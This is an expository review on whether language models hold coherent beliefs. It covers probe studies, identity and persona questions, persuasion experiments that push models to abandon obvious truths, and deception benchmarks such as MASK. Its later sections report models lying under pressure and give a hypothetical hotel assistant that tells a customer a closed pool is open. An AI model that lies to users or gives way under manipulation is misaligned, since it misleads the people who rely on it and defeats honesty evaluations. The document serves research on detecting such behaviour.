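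This is good evidence that a stated probability is not always the whole of what guides a decision, but weaker evidence against the one-value assumption. Suppose a model has a single degree of belief, but its report and decision each reflect it with some random error. Knowing both will then tell us more about the patient than knowing the report alone, just as two readings from an imprecise thermometer are better than one. Smolin and Wilder's *z* allows for such errors. When they held the inferred *z* fixed, decisions added little information about the truth in highly capable models, less than 5% on a different scale. That figure somewhat favors the one-value assumption, because they inferred *z* from all 16 outputs, including the decision they were testing.

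Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shift steadily towards the actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability rises. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with decisions that never shift the wrong way, and only Llama-4 Scout on fever clearly broke the pattern. The researchers note that passing both tests would show only that a model is indistinguishable from an agent that believes what it reports, and that a sophisticated deceiver might also pass.

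### Bets against stated beliefs

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger mismatch, from tests of seven models from 2024 and 2025. The study measured each model's confidence in a "yes" on 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. It then gave the model the market's probability, told it to form its own estimate, and required it to bet. A model should bet on "yes" if its own probability for the event is higher than the market's, and on "no" if it is lower.

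The models bet on the side that matched their measured confidence at most 79% of the time, and several strong models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Most of the models had placed sensible bets on a coin toss, so arithmetic was probably not the obstacle. Their bets also stayed stable when the researchers changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, which rewards caution. The correlation between the sides a model chose under the two goals was around 90%. Pal and colleagues infer that the models act consistently, but not in line with the confidence they express.

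However, only the betting prompt included the market's probability, which is itself evidence. Suppose a model estimates 60% and then sees that the market's probability is 70%. If it moves to 66%, it should still bet on "no". If it moves all the way to 70%, it has no reason to prefer either side, yet the prompt requires a bet. Deferring to the market could therefore make the choice of side arbitrary, but it would not explain why some models chose the wrong side most of the time. Something more systematic must have influenced those bets, possibly the worked example in the published betting prompt, which describes someone betting on "yes". Because such features of the prompt are the same for every bet, they could also help explain why the bets agree with one another. Asking for a probability at the end of the betting conversation would show whether the model had changed its estimate or was betting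 against it.

The other two experiments by Pal and colleagues did not use the market. In one, models answered trivia questions and could instead call a search tool, which the prompt described as reliable, if they were unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it changed the answer. They scored each model from −1 to 1, where 1 means that it always searched less, or kept its answer more, as its confidence rose. Most scores were positive but well below 1. They also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score for keeping its answer was 0.59 when confidence meant the share of repeated answers that agreed, and 0.04 when it meant the probability of the token for "true".

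Pal and colleagues conclude that the different measures do not all measure the same underlying quantity. They consider two explanations plausible, that the measures are faulty and that models have no fixed confidence to measure. The Llama result supports at least the first explanation, because the behaviour was the same both times and only the measure of confidence differed.

Some mismatches between a model's stated confidence and its decisions concern how it treats the stakes more than what it believes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often state their uncertainty accurately but act as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties are severe. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses ten and not answering scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%.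 A model that answers when it is 60% confident may have a definite degree of belief and ignore the penalty. Models can also misreport their reasons. When they choose between options that differ in several attributes, a rule fitted to their earlier choices predicts new ones well, but the attribute a model names as decisive only partly matches the rule. A model could misreport why it chose an option without misreporting how likely it thought the outcome was.

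### Beliefs that do not fit together

The one-value assumption concerns a single proposition, so a model could satisfy it and still have degrees of belief that are inconsistent with one another. Suppose a model thinks a patient has a 30% chance of being a smoker, a 40% chance of disease if they smoke, and a 10% chance if they don't. It should then give the patient a 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19% chance of disease. When Yamin and colleagues tested models on such calculations, the errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical baseline. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on these calculations.

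*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) adds that consistency depends on whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. When researchers asked about related propositions in separate conversations, the answers frequently violated basic rules, such as the rule that a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. Within one conversation, stronger models were mostly coherent. A shared conversation might let the model's beliefs affect one another, or the model might read its earlier answers and make the later ones fit.

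New evidence can lead to two different probabilities for the same proposition. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for a model to take account of evidence and measures how far each departs from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Suppose a model's answers put a patient's chance of disease at 20%, and the chance of a positive test at 90% for sick people and 30% for healthy ones. After a positive result, the theorem gives (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%, but the model might answer 60% when asked directly.

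Chen and colleagues found that some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic that often performed better on the task than the exact calculation. They conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is faulty. In the example, 60% could be closer to the truth than 43% because the 90% or the 30% is wrong. A researcher might then prefer 60% as the number that guides the model's behaviour, but would have to choose 43% as the number that the model's other commitments support.

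### What single decisions leave out

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that their test covers only true-or-false claims and one-time decisions. For a question with many possible answers, a model needs a probability for each, so one number is not enough. Their cases also provide little evidence about standing beliefs, such as one about Lake Baikal, because the prompt supplies most of the relevant details.

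Longer tasks require a model to carry an estimate forward and revise it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) followed models through series of experiments, using another language model to read their probabilities from their written reasoning. It tested whether these probabilities changed as a rational person's would. A rational person cannot expect her opinion to move in a particular direction, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident now. Her opinion should also move only about as much as her uncertainty falls. Someone who goes from 60% to 90% and back to 60% has changed her opinion twice but is no less uncertain than when she started. The models' probabilities moved too much, with the models drawing more from each new result than a rational agent would.

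*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similar weakness in games with hidden information. In the early rounds, changes in the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than changes in their stated beliefs did. Both followed it less closely as the game continued. At least in those early rounds, the internal and stated beliefs changed differently in response to the same evidence, which challenges the one-value assumption more directly than a noisy report would.

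### Whether model strength or the task explains the results

Smolin and Wilder's favourable result might be due to better models or to easier questions. We can't tell which by comparing their study with Pal and colleagues', because the two studies have no language model in common. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are also more recent.

Comparisons within a study are more useful. Smolin and Wilder gave all nine models the same questions, and a single *z* fitted the stronger models better, so strength matters on tasks like theirs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models, tested before any training as assistants, update more coherently. But strength is not the same as size, and Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, found that further training on code and mathematics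 made models' beliefs more consistent as a text continued, while making models larger did not by itself do so.

In Yamin and colleagues' results, how much adding the decisions reduced the error depended about as much on the task as on the model. The average reduction ranged from 4.9% to 15.2% across models, and from 2.1% for fever to 16.3% for heart disease across tasks. For DeepSeek R1 alone, adding the decisions reduced the error by 22% for heart disease and not at all for crying.

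In Pal and colleagues' experiments, consistency between confidence and action had an average correlation of 0.51 with how well a model did the task, but only 0.17 with how accurate its confidence was. These figures are rough because they come from seven models at most. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models, scored 0.44 for keeping its answer when challenged if it was confident, about half the score of GPT-4o mini. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would succeed on, although Claude models improved. It also found that several frontier models became more overconfident as a long task went on.

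The most likely explanation is that strength makes a model's estimates agree when every question presents the same evidence and asks for a considered judgement. It helps less when a prompt adds a market price, a tool or an insistent user, because these can influence the decision without affecting an estimate the model gives elsewhere. A good test would be to run GPT-5.6 Terra on Pal and colleagues' bets with and without the market price. Strength would explain most of the difference between the studies if the model bet in line with its stated probabilities in both conditions, whereas the task would explain most of it if the model did so only without the price.

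## Whether the weights, the conversation or the persona holds the belief

An insistent user can get a model to contradict an answer it gave a minute earlier. The two answers could come from different believers, or from one that has changed its mind. So before we can count a model's inconsistencies, we need to know whether the weights, the conversation or the persona holds the beliefs.

### The candidates

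Chalmers argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he looks for an entity that processes our messages and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, seems coherent in its beliefs and desires, has the beliefs it appears to have, and forms a single system.

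The weights fit these criteria poorly. They are an abstract function, they stay the same throughout a conversation, and they produce such different behaviour in different contexts that no single set of beliefs would explain it. Hardware also fits poorly, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each chip works on many conversations at once. An instance is not tied to a particular chip, so it survives such moves, but it ends if the service switches to a different model mid-conversation, as some do. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which many machines around the world jointly implement.

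Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread because a model stores vectors for each token it processes, and its later computations can use them. At token 101, a prediction in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). These links can carry plans as well as words. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the line began. A different model that took over then could not use the stored vectors. It would reread the transcript, compute its own vectors, and perhaps end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other.

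This argument works better for plans than for beliefs. The plan to write "rabbit" is not in the transcript, so the second model may never form it. But if a user told the first model that her name is Ada, the second model will read that in the transcript and form a state with the same content. Whether the belief has survived then depends on whether belief requires a particular inner representation, as representationalists hold, or only a pattern of behaviour.

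An instance can also change character completely. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B comes to describe itself as conscious, and asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they edited the vectors stored for the model's earlier replies, moving them towards the usual assistant character, it called itself a "language model" every time. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the persona depended partly on the stored vectors.

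If personas have an identifiable basis like this, a persona might be the believer. One version of this view ties the persona to a single conversation, so a new believer appears when the character changes. Beckmann and Butlin compare such a change to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his head. Most people would say he was still the same person. He also kept his memories, just as a new persona has access to everything the model stored under the old one. This supports treating the instance as the believer. But a persona's beliefs and values fit together better than those of an instance that has changed character, so they predict its behaviour better.

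The other version treats a persona as one believer wherever a given model adopts it. If two users tell the same persona conflicting news, it may believe both reports. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because in both cases different experiences explain the difference. This version requires clear boundaries between personas, and the evidence for them is still partial. Beckmann and Butlin leave three serious candidates for the believer: the instance and the two kinds of persona.

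The table shows how each candidate would classify a change from "True" to "False" about Lake Baikal.

| Holder | In two separate conversations | Within one conversation | When the persona changes | When the service switches models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | Two believers disagree |
| Instance | Two believers disagree | Change of mind | Change of mind | Two believers disagree |
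| Thread | Two believers disagree | Change of mind | Change of mind | Change of mind |
| Persona in one conversation | Two believers disagree | Change of mind | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |
| Persona across conversations | One believer with conflicting beliefs | Change of mind | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |

The weights do not change during a conversation, so if they hold the belief, it cannot change either, and they must somehow support both answers throughout. The table also shows how easily a researcher could explain away an inconsistency by choosing the belief's holder after seeing the answers. To avoid this, she has to choose the holder first or find independent evidence that the holder changed.

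### A truth direction that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied models' internal representations during conversations that change the models' answers. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "Yes" was correct as often as "No". For each question, they supplied each answer in turn as the model's reply and recorded the activations at the token "Yes" or "No". This showed how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then trained a probe on 90% of the questions to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and tested it on the rest.

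The probe worked well when no conversation came before the question. The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the true answer, and gave two examples. The probe now scored the false answers above the true ones. It had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. To correct for this, the researchers trained a new probe on questions from both settings, always labelling the answers by their actual truth, and used it for the main experiments.

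They summarise its performance by a *margin score*. If *φ*(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, before conversion to a probability, the margin is

*M* = Σ [*φ*(*q*, correct answer) − *φ*(*q*, incorrect answer)],

added up over all the questions. If the correct answer to one question scores 2 and the incorrect one scores −1, that question contributes 3. If the scores later become −0.5 and 1.5, it contributes −2. A negative total means that the probe favours the false answers overall, although a few large reversals could produce one while most questions stay the right way round.

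The researchers then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not taken part in, changing the speaker's name to Gemma's. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both cases, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. The percentages of questions Gemma answered correctly followed a similar pattern.

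| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The consciousness questions are a weak test of truth because the researchers counted denying conscious experience as the correct answer for the model, and that scoring is disputed. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and the reversal on those was complete.

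The margin also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the probe's scores for related questions hardly changed, and a story about a conscious language model changed them only somewhat more. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the largest version, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

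### A change of mind, a role or a broken probe

We could say that the model changed its mind about chakras, but only if the believer is something that can change during the conversation, such as the instance. The replayed conversations are consistent with this, since an instance has no record of who wrote its earlier replies and could be persuaded by a transcript from any source. The argument between two copies is harder to reconcile with a change of mind, because someone who is persuaded by an argument does not usually return to her old view each time it is her turn to defend it.

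Lampinen and colleagues think role-play fits their results better. The model takes on a character, and its activations represent what is true according to that character. This would also explain why the margin moved much of the way back when the chakra conversation ended with an extra exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. If the persona holds the belief, the probe may still be detecting belief after the reversal, but the belief of a different persona. If the instance holds it, the same result shows that the instance is pretending, and that the pretence extends to its internal states.

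The remaining possibility is that the probe stopped measuring truth on the topic of the conversation, though it still worked on general facts. A steering experiment gives this some support. Steering along one direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" when no conversation came first, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakra conversation. However, the researchers fitted this direction at a different token from the probe's, and its effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation.

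To separate these readings, researchers could train a probe on many roles that get different facts wrong, labelling every answer by its actual truth, and test it on a new role. If the probe still ranked the true answers higher, the activations would contain a representation of which answers are true that the role had not changed and the original probe had missed. Researchers would then have to alter that representation and see what else changed. If it affected the model's choices while the character went on denying the truth, the instance would resemble an actor who says there is a cliff in front of her and walks safely across the stage. If a wide range of methods found no such representation, pretence would be less plausible. That would leave a change of mind or a new believer, which researchers could tell apart by ending the role and seeing whether the belief ends with it.

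Some roles may change a model less than others. Beckmann and Butlin cite *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) for the finding that convincing historical roles leave a model's truth representations largely intact. Models that become broadly malicious after training on a narrow task change more deeply. A model playing Charles Darwin may therefore keep its own view of genetics, unlike the model in the chakra conversation, which does not keep its view of chakras.

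### Opinions that shift as text accumulates

Ordinary tasks can change a model's answers too. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to the same questions before and after a task. In some tasks, two models debated or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds, with questions about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that might be unsafe. In others, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or did its own research on them, and answered 51 political survey questions. The models also did tasks in which their choice of tool implied a position, and another model judged which position it was. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed.

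| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated positions when another model tried to persuade it with facts. Under two of the persuasion methods, the stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed early in the conversation, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. If a single belief guided both what a model says and how it behaves, we would expect the two to change at about the same time.

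The debate figures may partly reflect role-play, because each model had to take a side and defend it, and could still have been playing that role when it answered afterwards. Many of the questions were also about values or whether to help with a request, and a model can change its policy on such requests without changing any belief about the world.

Some of the changes also don't look like responses to what the models read. GPT-5's share of conservative answers rose by 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 after progressive ones, an average net shift of 4.3 points towards the text's side. But 13.5% of its answers changed, so about 8.9% must have moved towards the text's side and 4.6% away from it. Some of the movement away might have happened even if the researchers had just asked the questions twice without a text.

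Geng and colleagues tested whether relevant information caused the shifts by hiding the sentences most closely related to each question. In a sample of conservative texts that had changed 90% of Grok 4's answers, hiding the ten most relevant sentences only reduced this to 86.7%. They conclude that the broader framing of a text matters more than specific information. But those ten sentences alone changed 76.7% of the answers. Hiding them may have had little effect only because the rest of a long book makes the same case.

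### Commitments under pressure

A model could change its mind about abortion or gun control and still have some beliefs that nobody could talk it out of. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for such beliefs by trying to get models to abandon five obvious truths: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, Madrid, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

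The researchers chose their moves based on the model's replies. They argued that it only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, appealed to friendship and trust, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its style of arguing. None of these moves provides evidence about the Earth or arithmetic. The researchers counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement, but not if it merely admitted uncertainty.

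All the models from 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted appeals to friendship and pointed out the manipulation, but gave in to further arguments about whether they could know anything. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these truths as claims to defend by argument, and withdrew them when they had no replies left.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because a model counted as giving in if it did so in just one of five runs. A model that gave in 20% of the time would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of doing so at least once in five independent runs. The study does not report how often models gave in, or how often they endorsed the falsehood instead of suspending judgement. Some prompts also told the model to state, without caveats, that the truth was false, so a model that complied might have been following an instruction.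 Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they acknowledge that a model can play along without saying so.

People also play along and change their minds under social pressure. Sokol and colleagues did not test people in the same conversations, so their experiment cannot show that models are less steadfast than people. They do predict that people would more often admit that they cannot answer the argument but keep the belief anyway, just as someone who can't refute Zeno's argument that motion is impossible still expects to reach the door. None of the models took this option when they gave in.

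As with people, we can check whether a model relies on a claim in other tasks. A barrister who argues that her client was at home doesn't rely on that claim when she decides whether to lend him her car. After giving in, GPT-4o described a flat Earth on which the sun moves overhead like a lamp, but a novelist could write the same description without believing it. A better test would be to have the model plan a long flight or work out the time in another country, and see whether it still relied on a round Earth.

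### Telling new evidence from a new believer

If a shift is a response to evidence, its size should depend on how good the evidence is, and it should reverse if the evidence turns out to be bad. Suppose a model gives the Lake Baikal claim a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5. A user then shows it a survey that it considers four times as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds should rise to 6, and the probability to about 86%. If the user then reveals that the survey was forged, the probability should return to about 60%. A friendly tone or a longer conversation should make no difference unless it affects how much the model should trust the user.

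It also should not matter who presents the evidence. Researchers could present the same arguments about chakras once as the model's own earlier replies and once as a transcript of two strangers. A model that responds only to the arguments should shift about equally in both cases, whereas one that continues a role should shift more when the arguments appear as its own replies. Lampinen and colleagues' comparison of conversations and stories suggests that the model continues a role, but the stories also had different content.

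These checks would distinguish evidence from role-play, but they wouldn't settle who received the evidence. To find out, researchers could show the survey to a model while it plays a tour guide, then end the role and ask the ordinary assistant about the lake. If the assistant says 86% and can explain that it saw a survey, it kept the information after the role ended, as we would expect if the instance is the believer. If it says 60% until someone shows it the survey again, only the tour guide had learned anything, and the case for treating the persona as the believer would be much stronger.

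## Whether a model can lie without a single belief

Suppose the model playing the tour guide has read the survey and now thinks Lake Baikal probably holds more water than the Great Lakes, but tells a visitor the opposite. This looks like a lie if the tour guide holds that belief, and like an honest mistake if the survey never affected what the tour guide believes. Safety researchers want to tell these cases apart because a model that hides what it knows could pass tests it should fail.

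### What lying requires

*Lying and Deception* discusses the standard philosophical definition, on which you lie if you say something you believe is false, intending to deceive. Some philosophers deny that the intent is necessary. For example, a defendant may deny what everyone in court has seen him do on film, and we might call this a lie even though he can't hope to fool anyone. Both views require the liar to believe that what he says is false.

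A liar also has to say something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), nobody can lie by omission, so a seller who keeps quiet about a leaking roof may deceive the buyer but does not lie. Philosophers debate whether a lie has to be an assertion. An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead, for example, is not asserting it, because he is not vouching for its truth.

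Language models can recognise this distinction in stories. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models stories in which a character says sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This sounds absurd as an assertion, because asserting something represents the speaker as believing it. When the character was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted such sentences 53 percentage points more often on average with reasoning on, and 40 points more often with it off. But these judgements are about a fictional character, and do not show that a model treats its own outputs as assertions.

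### Which assumptions a charge of lying needs

A liar does not need a single store of beliefs. Someone who knows how to spell "dreamt" but says that no English word ends in "mt" is mistaken rather than lying, because she can't bring the word to mind. For her to be lying, the belief she contradicts would have to be available to her when she speaks, but her other beliefs would not have to be.

A liar also doesn't need one value for all purposes. Suppose Lewis is standing on Nassau Street, sure that it runs east–west, and tells a tourist that it runs north–south to mislead him. Lewis has lied, even though he would have believed what he said if he had been on the train.

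Accusing someone of lying doesn't require the one-attitude assumption either, but the accuser has to specify which attitude she means. George, the QAnon supporter, may be loyally committed to the claim that Trump is running the government while factually believing that Biden is. If he says that Trump is, he is insincere by the standard of factual belief but not by the standard of his group.

However, the same holder must have the belief and make the statement. A nurse who has not read a patient's chart does not lie if she tells the patient's daughter that there is no allergy, even if the chart lists one. We may not need to decide exactly what the holder is, as long as every plausible candidate has the belief and makes the statement.

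Showing that a model lied often requires more than meeting these conditions for lying, because researchers usually find out what the model believes in one setting and collect the suspected lie in another.

### Disagreement between probes and answers

Because probes such as those of Burns and colleagues were often slightly more accurate than models' own answers, some researchers concluded that models say things they "know" to be false. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this interpretation using two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions. A model and a probe can disagree, for example, on whether the singer Sting is a police officer, with the model giving a high probability to "yes" while the probe favours "no".

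Liu and colleagues distinguished three kinds of disagreement between a model's answers and a probe. In *confabulation*, the model's answer is confident and wrong, but the probe's confidence is low. In *heterogeneity*, the model and the probe do well on different groups of questions. In what they call "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong. This last pattern was common in only one set of questions, where the probe also made many errors. They add that the pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

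Heterogeneity looks more like fragmentation than lying. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe was 88.6% accurate, and a weighted average of the two was 90.5% accurate. Each may have drawn on information the other lacked, although averaging two noisy readings of the same state could also improve accuracy.

### How MASK measures lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, look for lies without using probes. They define a lie as a statement *S* that differs from the model's belief *B*, made with the intent of causing someone to believe *S*. Their benchmark has about 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure is as follows:

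1. Give the model a *pressure prompt*, in which honesty conflicts with some other aim, such as writing a persuasive press statement. A second language model, acting as a judge, extracts what the reply says about the proposition. This is *S*.
2. Ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For true-or-false propositions, add two indirect questions. If the replies agree, they give *B*.
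3. Count a lie if *S* and *B* differ. Count evasive replies separately.
4. Compare *B* with the truth to measure accuracy.

A model lies if it puts the poverty rate at 11.4% when asked neutrally but below 5% under pressure. If it says "below 5%" both times, it is honest but wrong. When the model's neutral answers disagree with each other, or it doesn't know the rate, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and don't count its answer under pressure as a lie.

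They published results for about 30 models in March 2025. The table gives percentages for five of them, all since replaced by newer models.

| Model | Lies in one run | Lies at least once in ten runs | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.5 | 67.4 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

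Whether Claude lied depended mostly on the prompt and not on chance. It lied at least once in ten runs on 42.1% of the examples. If it had an independent 26.6% chance of lying on every run of every example, that figure would be about 95% (1 − 0.734¹⁰).

Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more. This is partly because a model without a consistent belief can't be scored as lying, which makes weak models look honest. When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases of "no belief", larger models still lied more in single runs, but the correlation was weaker, and it disappeared in the ten-run measure.

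The procedure assumes that a belief revealed in one conversation carries over to another, as do Ying and colleagues' labels for lies told to please an expert. Ren and colleagues try to keep the belief from changing by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence, but they check consistency only among the neutral replies. The comparison therefore requires the belief to have the same value in both settings. It also requires the same holder to be present in both, or at least holders who share the belief. Ren and colleagues also build the intent to mislead into the scenarios instead of testing for it.

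In one of their checks, they continued the pressured conversation after GPT-4o had replied, asking a question designed to remove the pressure and recording whether it admitted to having lied. Its reports agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the clearly honest or dishonest cases. By their main figures, about 67% of such cases were lies (44.5 out of 66.3), so a model that always confessed would have scored 67%. GPT-4o's reports were more accurate than that, but it could have produced them by rereading its answer and noticing that it was false. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against this kind of inference because a follow-up question changes the model's internal state before the model answers it.

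### Changed beliefs and played roles

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test a lie detector properly. They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a case, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it wants. They can guess that an animal wants something such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. But they are unsure what a language model wants or believes, and in a plain conversation its only actions are its words.

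Context can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning and stopped only after strong contrary evidence or contrived prompts. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it identified as Gemini again as soon as they said it could stop role-playing. They think the plain instruction changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but sincere, although comparing it with the model's answer in a neutral conversation would make it look like a lie.

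A model can also treat a described situation as role-play. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows about a recent incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes, but in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. When asked who would write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were.

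If the persona is the speaker, the agent lies to the President, as Iago lies to Othello. If the speaker is instead the model instance, it may be no more a liar than Shakespeare was for writing Iago's lines. MASK labels the reply dishonest without specifying which of the two is the speaker.

Even a false answer to a real user might be a reflex. For example, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

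Smith and colleagues also found that MASK can miss lies. In one case, a church's AI assistant admitted that the staff knew about rodents in the building but made up the claim that the rodents were nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK counted the reply as honest because it tests only whether the assistant admits that the staff know. Smith and colleagues consider such errors less serious when researchers use MASK to compare models than when they use it to label individual replies.

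### One answer with three explanations

Suppose a hotel uses a language model to plan staffing and answer customers' questions. The model's instructions include a brochure that mentions an outdoor pool and, much further down, a note that the pool is closed in May. A customer asks whether she can swim in May. The model first fills in the staff rota for the week of her stay, assigning no lifeguard, and then tells her that the pool will be open.

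Smith and colleagues regard actions that contradict a speaker's assertions as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. But at least three explanations fit the rota and the reply. The model may be *lying*, in that it takes the pool to be closed and says otherwise to get the booking. It may be playing a *role*, in that it assumes the hotel is fictional and writes what an eager salesperson would say, without expecting to mislead anyone. Or its information may be split into two *fragments*, so that the note guides the rota but the reply depends only on the brochure, which would make the reply a sincere mistake.

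Shkolnikov suggests a way to test for the first explanation. A system could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and deny it, but it wouldn't choose the denial in order to mislead. Researchers should therefore check whether a model is more likely to tell a falsehood when doing so brings an advantage. In the hotel case, they could have a second customer say that he wants quiet and will book only if the pool is closed. The table shows what we would expect the model to say about the pool after this and two other changes.

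| Change | Lie | Role | Two fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer will book only if the pool is closed | "Closed" | "Closed" | "Open" |
| The note about the pool comes just before the question | "Open" | "Open" | "Closed" |
| The model has good evidence that the customer is real and will rely on the answer | "Open" | "Closed" | "Open" |

The first two changes distinguish fragmentation from the other explanations. A lying model already has the information in the note, so moving the note should make no difference, whereas a fragmented model may now use that information in its reply. The third change distinguishes lying from playing a role, provided the model is unwilling to mislead real people. If it still says "open" to someone it takes to be a real customer, playing a role doesn't stop the answer from being a lie, because the customer doesn't know about the role.

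### Whether a local belief is enough

Someone can accuse the hotel model of lying while conceding that it has no settled belief about the pool from one conversation to the next, because the accusation concerns what it believed when it replied. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a statement as a lie only if the model holds a contrary belief in the same context, whereas some earlier work accepted a contrary belief in any context.

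The case of Lewis and the tourist supports them, but there is a limit to how local the belief can be. Suppose we give every reply its own row in an access table, and the reply is our only evidence of what the model believes in that row. Then we would have to say the model believed the pool was open when it said so, and no reply could be a lie. For a reply to be a lie, the belief it contradicts must therefore do something besides produce that reply. It could guide the model's reasoning before the reply, or help the model choose a falsehood that the customer won't detect.

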